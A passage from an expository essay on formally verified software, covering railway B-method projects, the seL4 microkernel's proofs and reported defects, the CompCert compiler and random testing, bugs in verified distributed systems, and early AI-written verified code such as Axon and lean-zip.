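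The configuration files describe a particular line, including where the track sections and switches are and how they connect. The proofs assume that this description has certain properties, which someone has to check separately. For Météor, RATP wrote a tool that worked backwards from the generated data to the original description of the line, and the comparison revealed what Boulanger and Gallardo call "a great many errors". On the San Juan metro in Puerto Rico, Siemens had about 300 such properties to check, and Atelier B ran out of memory on about 80 of them. According to *Automated Property Verification for Large Scale B Models with ProB*, finding the faults by hand took about one person-month, and another tool, ProB, later found exactly the same ones in a few minutes.

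The first step, translating requirements from ordinary language into a B model, also has no proof. Lecomte writes that a requirement of two or three lines can become a full page of mathematics, and that only specialists can judge whether the two match. He mentions a metro autopilot whose software was fully proved but could not stop a train at a platform, because the specification was wrong. At Roissy, the developers adapted the requirements from a shuttle at Chicago's O'Hare airport. Abrial says this caused a number of problems, which they discovered only while building the model. Siemens therefore derives its functional tests from the informal requirements and never from the B model, since tests based on it would repeat its mistakes.

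Developers can also add their own rules to Atelier B's prover, and a wrong rule could let it accept a false proof. The Roissy project had 290 rules to validate. A separate prover validated 243 automatically, and people validated the other 47 partly or wholly by hand.

The proofs also assume that the computer executes the program correctly. Trains are full of electrical interference, which can corrupt memory, so Siemens combines B with the *Vital Coded Processor*, a technique developed for SACEM. It stores every variable X as a pair of whole numbers: the ordinary value X_F and a control value X_C. Dollé gives the relation between them:

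X_C = −(2^k · X_F mod A) + B_X + D

A and 2^k are fixed numbers around 10^14. B_X is a signature that depends on the variable and the calculations that produced it, and D changes every program cycle. If interference changes X_F from 12 to 44, the two numbers no longer match. If the program reads the wrong variable, B_X is wrong, and if it reuses a value from the previous cycle, D is wrong.

A separate analysis tool computes the expected output signatures from the source code in advance. At the end of each cycle, a hardware device compares them with the actual signatures and, if they differ, switches every output to its most restrictive setting. The chance that a wrong value passes this check is about 1 in 10^14. The check also catches compiler errors unless the analysis tool makes the same ones, so Siemens can use an ordinary commercial compiler. It cannot catch a design error, because a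 processor that correctly executes a flawed program still produces the expected signatures.

### Why trains suited proof

A train protection system does much the same job for decades. The vital software on Météor runs as a single uninterruptible task that repeats every 350 milliseconds. It works with whole numbers, true-or-false values and tables. The Roissy developers note that their process suits software without floating-point arithmetic, which had caused trouble for SPARK's provers on SHOLIS. The rules for keeping trains apart also change little from one line to the next, so manufacturers can reuse their models and proofs.

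RATP was an unusually demanding customer. It paid for the tool, required its supplier to use it, and then checked the results with its own staff. Lecomte and colleagues say that, in their experience, companies take up formal methods only when a standard or a customer requires them, or when they make a process about ten times faster. Events in Paris in the 2000s support this, as European procurement rules no longer allowed RATP to insist on B, and some suppliers chose methods that did not include proof. Ter Beek and colleagues report that industrial use of B for software has recently declined outside the railways.

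Trains can also nearly always reach a safe state by stopping. This simplifies the specification, because the software can apply the brake whenever it cannot determine where a train is. It also makes hardware faults easier to handle, because the Vital Coded Processor only has to detect an error and stop the train, without working out the correct value. Finally, it reduces how much software needs a proof. On Canarsie, the code that drives the motor can be wrong without causing a collision, because the proved code monitors the train's speed and can apply the emergency brake. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its control software has to keep working after a fault until the aircraft has landed.

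## Functional correctness of an operating system kernel: seL4

An operating system's kernel cannot respond to an error by stopping, either, because every other program on the machine depends on it. The kernel has full control of the hardware. It allocates memory and processor time, passes messages between programs, and keeps each program out of the others' memory. In 2009, researchers in Sydney completed a machine-checked proof that the C code of seL4, a very small kernel, does what its specification requires. The project has recorded no case since then of the proved code violating its specification, but until July 2026 a program with the right permissions could crash some of the proved versions.

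### Why kernel defects matter

The processor stops an ordinary program from using memory that belongs to another program. Nothing similar protects the machine from its own kernel, so any kernel bug can potentially cause arbitrary damage (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, 2014). Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) describes five attacks that an unreleased AI model built against widely used browsers and operating systems. One runs an attacker's code on a Linux machine without the user clicking on anything.

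seL4 is a *microkernel*, which means that device drivers and most other services run outside it as ordinary programs. Heiser estimates that a conventional kernel is typically about a thousand times larger. Small size alone does not make a kernel safe, though. He notes that QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems built on microkernels, have all had critical vulnerabilities.

Programs on seL4 need a *capability* for almost everything they do. A capability is an unforgeable token that gives its holder certain rights over an object, such as a block of memory. Klein and colleagues describe six system calls, which are the requests a program can make of the kernel. Five require a capability, and the sixth just gives up the program's turn on the processor.

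### The chain of proofs

The main proof connects four descriptions of the kernel, each a refinement of the one before:

1. The *abstract specification* defines the effect of each system call, but not how the kernel achieves it.
2. The *executable specification* adds the data structures and algorithms. A tool generates it from the Haskell prototype.
3. The *C code* is the version that programmers wrote by hand for speed.
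4. The *binary* is the machine code that the processor runs.

The scheduler, which decides which program runs next, shows how the levels differ. The original abstract specification let it pick any program that was ready to run. The executable specification requires it to pick the one with the highest priority, and the C code finds that program by following pointers in memory.

Around 80% of the properties in the design proof are about preserving invariants. For example, if the scheduler keeps waiting programs in a list where each entry points to the next and the previous one, the invariant is that going forward one entry and then back always leads to the starting point. The provers have to show that the scheduler preserves this invariant and that no other pointer operation in the kernel can damage the list.

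Two design choices keep such proofs manageable. Most system calls first check all their arguments without changing anything, then carry out the request in a phase that cannot fail. The kernel also runs with interrupts mostly switched off and checks for waiting interrupts only at a few chosen points. A proof for an existing kernel would have been much harder.

Later security proofs showed that a program cannot change data (integrity) or learn it (confidentiality) without authorisation. According to a timeline by Heiser (2022), the team proved integrity in 2011, then confidentiality and the correctness of the translation from C to binary in 2013.

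Integrity carries over from the specification to the code fairly directly. If the specification never allows an unauthorised write, code that refines it never makes one. Confidentiality is harder to carry over. Suppose a specification lets an operation return either 0 or 1, and the code returns one bit of somebody's password. The specification allows either result, so the code is a valid refinement, but it leaks the bit. The team therefore had to remove such free choices from the specification before proving confidentiality.

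The confidentiality proof also restricts how people can use the kernel. It applies to groups of programs called domains, each of which runs in fixed time slots. Until 2026, developers had to compile a single timetable into the kernel for the life of the system. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 proofs, then delivered a proved version that can switch timetables while running, for example after start-up.

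### The 160 bugs

In 2009, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, according to *Proof Statistics*, a page from Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built the kernel. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C. It left out the assembly and the other 1,200 lines of C, which start up the kernel.

The group found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 through testing and student projects before the C proof began in earnest and 144 during the proof. If all 144 were in the proved code, it had 19 defects per KLOC after light testing. Cleanroom's average was 3.3 from first execution, but the two figures measure different things, because Cleanroom's testers counted failures they observed on random inputs, while seL4's provers had to deal with every mismatch, including ones that would rarely matter in use.

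The developers were still building the kernel and had not given it the testing that a finished product gets, so these results also don't show that testing finds only a tenth of the bugs. The SHOLIS comparison between provers and test writers is better evidence of how well testing finds bugs.

The proof also changed the specification and design. Klein (2009) reports that the first refinement step, between the two specifications, led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these changes fixed bugs in the algorithms or design, and the rest made the proof easier. That is roughly 250 corrections before the C proof, though one bug may have needed several. As with SHOLIS, much of the benefit came from proofs about the design.

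### Defects reported since 2009

The seL4 Foundation, which has managed the project since 2020, reports in *seL4 Proofs* that more than 15 years of tests and use have revealed no functional correctness defects in the proved code, and no integrity defects since the integrity proof was finished. The developers still run hundreds of tests on every change.

The claim has the same limitation as the one about line 14, since a valid proof already rules out such defects. It is still informative because the proof uses a mathematical model of C, and if that model were wrong, the proved code could misbehave in practice. The code has also been public since 2014, so outsiders can look for counterexamples.

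The Foundation also reports small defects in every class of unproved code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. The security defects below come from three sets of its release notes: *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024), *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) and *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026).

| Fixed in | Defect | Versions of the kernel | Affects proved versions? |
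|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Crash when sending an interrupt to a virtual processor | Multicore Arm with virtual machines | No |
| November 2025 | Crash from faulty records of virtual processors | x86 with virtual machines | No |
| July 2026 | Attacker can run code with the kernel's full powers | 64-bit x86 with virtual machines | No |
| July 2026 | Crash during cache maintenance | 32-bit Arm without virtual machines | Yes |
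| July 2026 | One program can overwrite another's copy of a register | Arm with virtual machines | Yes |

The cache crash was in every earlier release. A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data, and programs can have the kernel synchronize it with main memory. A program could trigger the crash by mapping a block of memory, removing the table that made the block accessible, and then requesting synchronization for that block. The kernel did not check whether the block was still mapped, so the processor raised a fault while running the kernel, and the whole system crashed.

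The proof did not require this check because it assumed that cache operations are used correctly and have no effect on the kernel's behaviour. That assumption was false in this case, so the proof, though valid, did not apply. Exploiting the defect required capabilities that the standard tools for building fixed systems on seL4 do not give their components.

Another defect probably came from the specification. On 64-bit Arm, software managing a virtual machine could change a timer setting, and the kernel would sometimes change it back. Two people found this independently while working on the integrity proof. Proofcraft had already completed the functional correctness proof for that processor in 2024, so the code most likely matched a specification with the same mistake.

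Later in 2026, the developers audited the kernel versions that have no proofs and the unproved code in the versions that do. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting several of the issues fixed in the resulting release, 17.0.0. The Foundation says the audit improved the parts of the kernel that the proofs do not cover.

This comparison is useful because the same project produced both the proved and the unproved code. But the unproved code includes support for virtual machines and multicore processors, which is difficult to get right, so that difficulty may explain some of the difference in defects.

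### Which versions have proofs

Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean* that downloading seL4 does not give someone a verified kernel. The user also has to choose a version that has a proof. The table shows the strongest proof coverage for each type of processor in late 2026. It combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with Proofcraft's recent results and the list of compiler proofs in Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

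| Version | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm with virtual machines | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V with mixed-criticality support | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No |

In June 2026, Proofcraft finished the functional correctness proof for mixed-criticality support on RISC-V. This support lets critical and less critical programs share a processor while meeting deadlines. In August, Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm.

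Proof coverage also depends on the circuit board. In 2024, 18 of 32 platform configurations had a proof, according to the seL4 Foundation's *sel4 verification*. By November 2025, every supported Arm platform had at least one proved version. No proof yet covers a single kernel running on several processor cores, which most modern computers have. Proofcraft is working on a simpler arrangement that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core.

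### What the proofs assume

All these results depend on assumptions about the hardware and about the remaining unproved code.

The *hardware* must behave as the formal model predicts. For 32-bit Arm, the binary proof uses a model of the processor's instructions that researchers at Cambridge compared extensively with real chips. These comparisons can find errors in the model, but they cannot cover every state of the chip. The hardware must also be free of tampering and run within its operating limits.

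The proofs also rely on *assembly code*, which programmers write in the processor's own instructions. This code handles entry to and exit from the kernel and direct access to hardware. seL4's current list of assumptions gives its length as about 340 lines for Arm.

The processor's *caches* hold data and recent translations from the addresses a program uses to physical locations in memory. If the kernel takes a block of memory away from a program but leaves the old translation in place, the program may still be able to use the block. The proof assumes that the kernel manages the caches correctly, including clearing old translations whenever necessary.

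The proof has a related weakness in how it treats *virtual memory*, the mechanism behind these translations. The kernel's own memory accesses also go through virtual memory. The team identified by hand the conditions that keep those accesses safe and proved that the kernel meets them, but they could have missed a condition.

The *boot code* has to leave the kernel in a consistent starting state, because the proof that each system call preserves the invariants is useful only if they hold to begin with. The team verified an earlier version of this code, but the current proofs leave out about 1,200 lines of it.

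*Direct memory access* lets devices such as network cards write to memory without going through the processor. A faulty driver could make a card overwrite the kernel's memory, which the driver itself cannot access. Some machines have a unit that restricts what devices can reach, but none of the proved versions takes it into account. Developers must therefore do without such devices or make sure that the drivers use them safely, which may mean proving the drivers correct too.

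Further proofs could remove several of these assumptions. Trustworthy Systems' *The Proof* notes that other groups have verified assembly code and low-level hardware management, though combining such results in one framework is still a research problem.

### Timing channels

The confidentiality proof covers information that the kernel stores, but not information that a program can infer from how long something takes. The project has always acknowledged this gap.

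Suppose a program T uses a secret number between 0 and 63 to look up an entry in a table, and each entry occupies a different part of the cache. Another program, S, first fills the cache with its own data. T then looks up its entry, which pushes S's data out of that part of the cache. When S reads its data again, 63 parts load quickly and one loads slowly. The slow part reveals the secret number, although S never read T's memory.

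The Spectre attack, which researchers announced in January 2018, uses this effect. It exploits processors that predict which instructions come next and run them early. An attacker causes a wrong prediction that makes the processor read a secret. The processor discards the result when it detects the mistake, but a trace remains in the cache, which the attacker can recover by timing memory accesses. A kernel that matches its specification does not stop this, because neither the specification nor the hardware model includes the timing of memory accesses.

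The proposed defence is *time protection*, which Sison (2026), in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, describes. It has three parts:

- The kernel divides the larger caches between domains, so that one domain cannot push out another's data.
- It resets the smaller caches and other hidden state inside the processor core whenever it switches domains.
- It waits until a fixed time before starting the next domain, since the time needed for the reset could itself depend on what the previous domain did.

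Sharing memory makes this harder. Suppose S may send data to T through a shared page of memory, but T must not send anything back. When T reads the page, it can change which parts of the page are in the cache, and S can detect this by timing its own reads. Dividing the cache does not help, because both programs use the same page. Sison concludes that the kernel needs a way to clear only the affected parts of the larger cache.

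Researchers had built time protection for seL4 and tested it on Arm and x86 processors by 2019, and later moved it to a RISC-V processor with added hardware support. The proof that it works was still unfinished in July 2026. It requires a model of the processor's hidden state that includes everything that affects timing, and a chip that can reset or divide that state. If the manufacturer's description of the processor omits something that affects timing, the proof can be valid while a timing channel remains open.

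### The HACMS trials

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested seL4 against human attackers. Its HACMS programme (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems) ran from 2012 to 2017 and paid teams to rebuild the software of several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. A *red team* of professional security testers then tried to break in.

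The red team had taken control of the original quadcopter with little trouble. The developers then rewrote its flight software in languages that prevent common memory errors, and made it reject radio messages that did not come from its own ground station. For the next attempt, the red team had six weeks, the source code and the design documents, but could not take over the aircraft. seL4 was only part of this design. It ran on the quadcopter's mission computer, while the flight controller used a simpler operating system called eChronos.

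The helicopter trial tested seL4's isolation more directly. Engineers put the camera software in a Linux virtual machine on the mission computer and used seL4 to separate it from the critical functions. The attackers began with full administrator rights inside that virtual machine, as if they had already hacked the camera. They crashed the virtual machine but failed to break out of it or interfere with the flight. According to Heiser's timeline, the helicopter flew autonomously on seL4 in July 2015, and the final demonstrations against cyberattacks took place in April 2017.

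These results are impressive, especially because the attackers had more access than most real ones would. But DARPA did not test the same redesigned vehicles with an unproved kernel, so we cannot tell from the trials how much of the improvement came from the proof and how much from better languages, authenticated messages and separate components. One team's failure over a few weeks is also weak evidence of what a better-funded attacker could do in years. Isolation does not protect an aircraft from jammed radio or false GPS signals, because correct software will still act on bad data.

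The attack that failed on the helicopter later became possible on another version of seL4. The most serious defect fixed in July 2026 let a virtual machine, with help from the program managing it, escape and run code with full kernel privileges. The defect had been in the x86 virtual machine support, which has no proof, since the 2024 release.

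## Preserving a program's meaning: the CompCert compiler

The seL4 team checked the machine code its compiler produced for one program, the kernel. Xavier Leroy, of the French research institute Inria, set out to prove a compiler correct, so that one proof would cover every program it translates. His group first released this compiler, CompCert, in March 2008, and it now accepts almost all of C. When researchers ran random tests on CompCert and ten other C compilers, they found wrong translations in all eleven. CompCert's errors all came from parts of the compiler that had no proof.

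### What the theorem says

A wrong translation is hard to notice because the source code is correct. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that the version of the GCC compiler that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 miscompiled a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned "true".

To rule out such errors, Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), starts from a program's observable behaviour. This consists of its inputs and outputs, and whether it finishes, runs forever or "goes wrong", for example by reading outside an array. Running time and memory use don't count. Write S ⇓ B if the source program S can have behaviour B, and C ⇓ B if the compiled program C can. Whenever the compiler turns S into C without reporting an error, the following must hold:

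if S cannot go wrong, then for every B, C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B.

The compiled program refines the source program, meaning that it behaves only in ways the source program allows. It need not have every behaviour the source program allows, because C leaves some choices to the compiler. For example, C does not fix which function runs first in f() + g(). If f prints "a" and g prints "b", the source program allows both "ab" and "ba". A compiled program that always prints "ba" is correct, but one that prints only "a" is not.

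The theorem does not cover source programs that can go wrong. It also allows the compiler to stop with an error, and Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. A crash during compilation is therefore a nuisance but does not contradict the proof.

People who prove things about source code benefit most. According to CompCert's *Context and motivations*, if every behaviour of the source program meets some requirement, the compiled program meets it too.

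### Proved, checked and trusted passes

CompCert translates a program in many small passes, each with its own proof, and the proofs chain as refinements do. The table combines Leroy's description, later changes from the CompCert project's news page, and an audit by Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*.

| Stage | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
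| Preprocessing | Expands abbreviations and included files | Trusted |
| Parsing | Turns the text into a tree | Mostly proved since 2014 |
| Elaboration | Simplifies the tree and adds types | Trusted |
| Type checking | Checks that the types fit together | Proved since 2015 |
| Simplification | Makes type conversions and memory accesses explicit | Proved |
| Instruction selection | Chooses operations that suit the processor | Proved |
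| Optimisation | Removes repeated calculations, fills in known values | Proved |
| Register allocation | Assigns variables to the processor's registers | Checked after each run |
| Code and stack layout | Puts instructions in order and arranges local storage | Proved |
| Assembly output | Expands some instructions and prints them as text | Trusted |
| Assembling and linking | Produces the final machine code with other tools | Trusted |

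The project estimates that about 90% of the compiler's algorithms have a proof.

Register allocation shows how a proof can cover the work of unproved code. Registers are the few fast storage places inside a processor. Take this program:

```
x = read();
y = x + 1;
z = x * y;
print(z);
```

The third line uses both x and y, so they must be in different registers. If they shared one, the second line would overwrite x, and an input of 3 would produce 16 instead of 12. But z can reuse x's register, because the program doesn't use x again.

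Finding a good allocation is like colouring a map. Variables that the program needs at the same time are neighbours, registers are colours, and neighbours must have different colours. Leroy found the usual search method difficult to prove correct, so he left it unproved and wrote a small checker that he proved correct. After each run, the checker tests that no neighbours share a register, that no variable is in a hardware register that conflicts with it, and that whole numbers and floating-point numbers are in the right kinds of register. If a test fails, compilation stops.

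The proof for this pass relies on one invariant. At every point in the program, each variable that the program still needs has the same value in the source program as its register has in the compiled one. Leroy shows that every execution step preserves this invariant if the allocation passes the checks.

### The Csmith study

Yang and colleagues spent three years looking for bugs in C compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Csmith starts with a single function and chooses at random among the statements and expressions that could come next. If it chooses a call to a function that does not exist yet, it writes that function too.

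The hard part is making sure that each program has only one correct result. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, such as overflowing a signed integer, after which the program may do anything, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, such as the order of f and g above. Two correct compilers could give different results for a program that depended on any of these. Csmith therefore tracks what each pointer may point to and which variables each expression may change, and discards code that could be unsafe. It also adds run-time checks, for example to keep an array index within bounds.

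Each program prints a checksum, a number computed from the final values of its global variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the majority, they examined that compiler for a bug. This method would miss a mistake that all the compilers shared, but the researchers never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result.

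They reported more than 325 bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two compilers they tested most. About a third of these 281 bugs were wrong translations, and the rest were crashes. GCC's developers classed 25 of the GCC bugs as serious enough to hold up a release.

In CompCert, the first wrong translation involved this expression:

```
-1 <= (1 && x)
```

The right-hand side is 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but CompCert's code returned false because it used an unsigned comparison instead of a signed one. As an unsigned 32-bit number, −1 becomes 4,294,967,295, which is larger than 1. This bug and five similar ones were in the unproved front end, and Leroy responded by extending the proof to cover such conversions.

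Two other bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. The compiler produced an instruction with an offset of −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit offset field cannot hold a value below −32,768. The model omitted this limit, so the proof allowed the instruction. The assembler rejected it, so no wrong program resulted. Csmith also caused a handful of crashes in CompCert.

By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which researchers using Csmith could not find a wrong translation, despite about six CPU-years of testing. They never found one in CompCert's proved optimisation passes. In GCC, by contrast, 49 of the 66 bugs that developers had traced to a stage were in the machine-independent optimiser.

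Yang and colleagues concluded that developing optimisations together with a machine-checked proof benefits a compiler's users. They also insisted that proved compilers still need testing, because the models of C and of the processor can be wrong and the proof usually leaves out parts such as the parser. They added that CompCert lacked some useful C features at the time, and that few compiler developers had the skills to extend its proofs.

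### How strong the comparison is

This is the cleanest comparison in the record because the researchers tested proved and unproved compilers with the same tool and the same definition of a bug. The industrial Cleanroom projects and the HACMS trials had no such control group. CompCert also allows a comparison within a single product, since its unproved front end had the kind of bug that its proved passes lacked.

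Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamically allocated memory, so the six CPU-years of testing are not evidence about those features. Other generators have partly filled this gap. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) reports that a different technique, which changes a program in ways that should not affect its output, also found no bugs in CompCert's proved parts.

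CompCert's optimiser is also simpler than its rivals'. Leroy describes its methods as textbook technology from the early 1990s, and in his tests the code it generated was on average 12% slower than GCC's at the second optimisation level. A simpler optimiser has fewer places for bugs, but that is unlikely to fully explain CompCert's better record. Csmith found 11 wrong-translation bugs in GCC and LLVM that appeared even with optimisation off, and TCC, a small compiler that barely optimises, was much buggier than either.

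Testing and repair can also bring an unproved compiler close to zero errors on the same test. On a million random programs from Csmith, LLVM's rate of wrong translations fell from 0.2% in version 1.9 to 0.0002% in version 2.8, after its developers had fixed dozens of bugs that Csmith found. That rate applies only to programs like Csmith's, whereas CompCert's proof covers every program in its model of C.

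### Later defects by cause

Monniaux and Boulmé, who also develop an extended version of CompCert for the KVX processor, searched the code and its history for everything that could still produce a wrong translation. They found no defects in the proved parts. The table sorts the defects they found elsewhere, including some in the KVX version.

| Cause | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rocq and its conversion of proved code to OCaml | None known in CompCert | None |
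| Axioms that connect the proofs to unproved OCaml code | None known in CompCert | None |
| Reading of C | The size of the wrong array, 3 bytes instead of 4 | Wrong translation |
| Expansion of instructions | Faulty memory copying on four types of processor | Wrong translation |
| Printing of assembly | "nand" printed as "and" in the KVX version | Wrong translation |
| Model of the processor | Some instructions overwrite registers that the model leaves intact | None yet |

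Most of the bugs were in the code that expands and prints assembly instructions, which is part of the trusted base. Both tasks are tedious and have many cases, and some bugs survived because programs rarely use the instructions involved. Random testing found the "nand" bug.

Because of the defect in the processor model, CompCert could have had a serious bug despite a valid proof. When a processor calls a function, it may store the return address in a register. Many compilers make code faster by not saving this address elsewhere in functions that call no others. On some processors, a few of CompCert's instructions overwrote that register, although in the model they left it unchanged. CompCert did not use the shortcut on those processors. If someone had added it, every proof would still have succeeded, but some functions would have returned to the wrong place.

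The model of C raises a similar problem, because two projects' proofs can both be valid yet assume different meanings for the same C program. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Heiser's reason for not relying on CompCert to compile seL4: nobody can be certain that CompCert's assumptions about C match those in seL4's proofs.

Rocq itself has had about one critical bug a year, but an accidental false proof would have to rely on such a bug without anyone noticing. Monniaux and Boulmé think academics pay too much attention to Rocq's conversion to OCaml and to axioms, neither of which had caused a known wrong translation. They would prefer systematic tests of the assembly printer and comparisons of the processor models with real machines. *Testing a Formally Verified Compiler* (2023) describes how developers combined tests and proofs when extending CompCert.

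They also say that CompCert's releases have had many orders of magnitude fewer bugs than ordinary compilers. That comparison probably overstates the effect of the proof, since CompCert is smaller and has far fewer users to report bugs.

Release notes since the audit list similar defects. NewReleases' *github AbsInt/CompCert v3.13* reports that version 3.13 corrected a character type that should have been unsigned on 64-bit Arm. Version 3.14 fixed a wrong instruction for setting up local storage on Windows, according to NewReleases. The February 2026 release, described in NewReleases' *CompCert 3.17*, fixed errors in the elaboration of switch statements and in compile-time calculations, both in the unproved front end. It also fixed unsupported memory instructions on 64-bit Arm.

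The proved part now covers some older sources of error, such as the handling of bit fields, which pack several small values into one machine word. In March 2026, the project announced that CompCert had qualified for use on a computer in ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. For the first time, developers of critical avionics software could claim credit towards certification for using a particular compiler.

Unproved compilers still have many bugs. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) reports 122 from 72 hours of testing GCC and LLVM, 26 of them in the optimisation stages. The effects it describes are crashes and similar failures of the compilers themselves, so the total is not comparable with CompCert's count of wrong translations.

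### A compiler proved by AI

Researchers have begun to run similar tests on software with AI-written proofs, including a compression library. Rinard (2026) tested Axon, a compiler for a small language, in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*. An AI agent had written both Axon and its Lean proofs under his supervision.

Axon handles all its optimisations the way CompCert handles register allocation. The optimisers are unproved, and a proved checker examines each result. In one case, Axon's register allocator let an unneeded value overwrite one that the program still needed. The checker rejected the allocation, so the compiler discarded it.

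The parts outside the proof did much worse. Rinard's system ran random instruction sequences on both Axon's processor model and a real processor, and 82% of the first 8,200 sequences revealed a defect. For example, the model ordered negative floating-point numbers backwards. Most of the failures had the same few causes. After AI agents made five repairs, another 4,600 sequences revealed no defects.

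*Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026) describes another such defect, which Rinard found while Axon was still in development. The register allocator was using x18, a register that macOS reserves. An ordinary test program exposed the mistake by giving the wrong result, but Rinard thinks a project relying on proof alone could easily have missed it.

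## Defects in what the proof takes on trust

Most of CompCert's known wrong translations came from its trusted base. For most proved programs, the trusted base includes the compiler, the proof checker, interface code and a runtime. Interface code connects the proved part to the network, the disk and the user, and a defect in it usually harms one product. A runtime is the library of support routines that every program in a language needs, so a defect in it can harm all of those programs. A defect in a proof checker could, in principle, undermine any proof it has accepted.

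### Interface code

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several servers, so the service keeps running if one crashes. The servers follow a protocol to agree on the order of changes, even when messages arrive late, twice or not at all. These protocols are notoriously hard to implement. By 2017, research groups had built three such systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar.

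Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in them. They read the code and specifications and listed assumptions that might be false. They also built a fuzzer, a tool that disturbs a program to see whether it fails. Theirs duplicated and reordered network packets, cut disk writes short and returned false errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they also tried bugs known from unproved systems. They found 16 bugs:

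| | Specification | Interface code | Verification tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Verdi | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Chapar | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Five of the 11 interface bugs concerned communication, three concerned the disk, and three concerned limits on resources such as memory. Nine of the 11 could make a server crash or hang.

One of Chapar's bugs broke causal consistency, the main property its developers had proved. Suppose Ann posts "Draft" and then replaces it with "Lunch?". Ben sees "Lunch?" and answers "Yes". Under causal consistency, anyone who sees Ben's answer can also see the question that led to it. But the network may deliver the packet containing "Draft" twice. In a test with this structure, a third server treated the second copy as a new change and overwrote the question, so a reader there saw "Yes" next to "Draft". The proof assumed a reliable network, but the unproved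 code sent messages by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate packets.

A bug in Verdi's unproved code could destroy data. Verdi keeps a log of changes on disk and, after every 1,000 events, saves a snapshot of the whole state. The code deleted the old snapshot before writing the new one, so a server that crashed between the two steps lost its data.

The two specification bugs did not harm the running systems, but they would have allowed harmful code to pass verification. IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request only once. The code did so anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not regard it as a bug. In Chapar, an example program contained a check that could never fail, because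 its condition was always true at that point.

None of this contradicted the theorems. University of Washington slides on Verdi had already listed the interface code, which its developers called the "thin, unverified shim", among the things users had to trust. IronFleet had the least unproved code of the three systems and no interface bugs. Its developers had proved, for instance, that every message fits into one packet, while two of Verdi's crashes came from messages that were too large.

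Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for bugs in the protocols themselves and found none. For comparison, they sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warned against comparing the totals, because the unproved systems have far more features and users, and because they had read bug reports for those systems instead of searching the code.

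The sample also suggests that a protocol proof covers little of a large system, since only 12 of the 555 bugs (2%) were protocol bugs. Storage accounted for 230 and management tools for 160. Protocol bugs may do more damage than most, but an operator who wants fewer failures would need proofs, or better tests, for much more than the protocol.

Safety engineers on a mailing list disagreed about what the study showed. Faria (2017) objected that quoting the number of bugs without the result about protocols was misleading. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, answered that the proper comparison is with systems checked by other techniques, and he wanted to know which technique gives the most reliable software for a fixed budget. Faria agreed that this was an open question but doubted that it had a single answer, because different techniques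 suit different problems. Jones is right that the study can't establish whether proof is worth the money, because it has no data on costs. But it doesn't need a control group to show where the defects were.

Proving more of a system moves the boundary between proved and unproved code but does not remove it. Verdi's disk bugs are a good argument for a proved file system, and researchers at MIT had built one, FSCQ, with a machine-checked proof that it recovers correctly from a crash. In 2018, Jayashree Mohan and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin tested it with CrashMonkey, a tool that simulates crashes after short sequences of file operations. They found that FSCQ could lose data even after a program had called fdatasync, which is supposed to guarantee that the data is on disk. The cause was an optimisation in the unproved code that connects FSCQ's Haskell code to C.

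Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing interface code separately from the proved code, which is much less work than testing the whole system. Their test kit, which also checks specifications and tools, detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

### Runtimes and compilers

One of Verdi's crashes happened inside proved code. When a server has been offline, the lead server lists the changes that server missed, using a function that calls itself once for each change. Each call uses stack memory, which the runtime limits. If a server was more than 500,000 requests behind, the lead server ran out of stack memory and crashed, and the same request could then crash its replacement. Fonseca and colleagues count this among the interface bugs. The proof shows that the function returns the right list if it finishes, but does not cover how much memory the function needs.

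A library called lean-zip provides a more recent test. Early in 2026, ten AI agents rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved the result correct. In a talk that March, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, the chief architect of Lean, summed this up as "Not tested. Proved." One of the main theorems is:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

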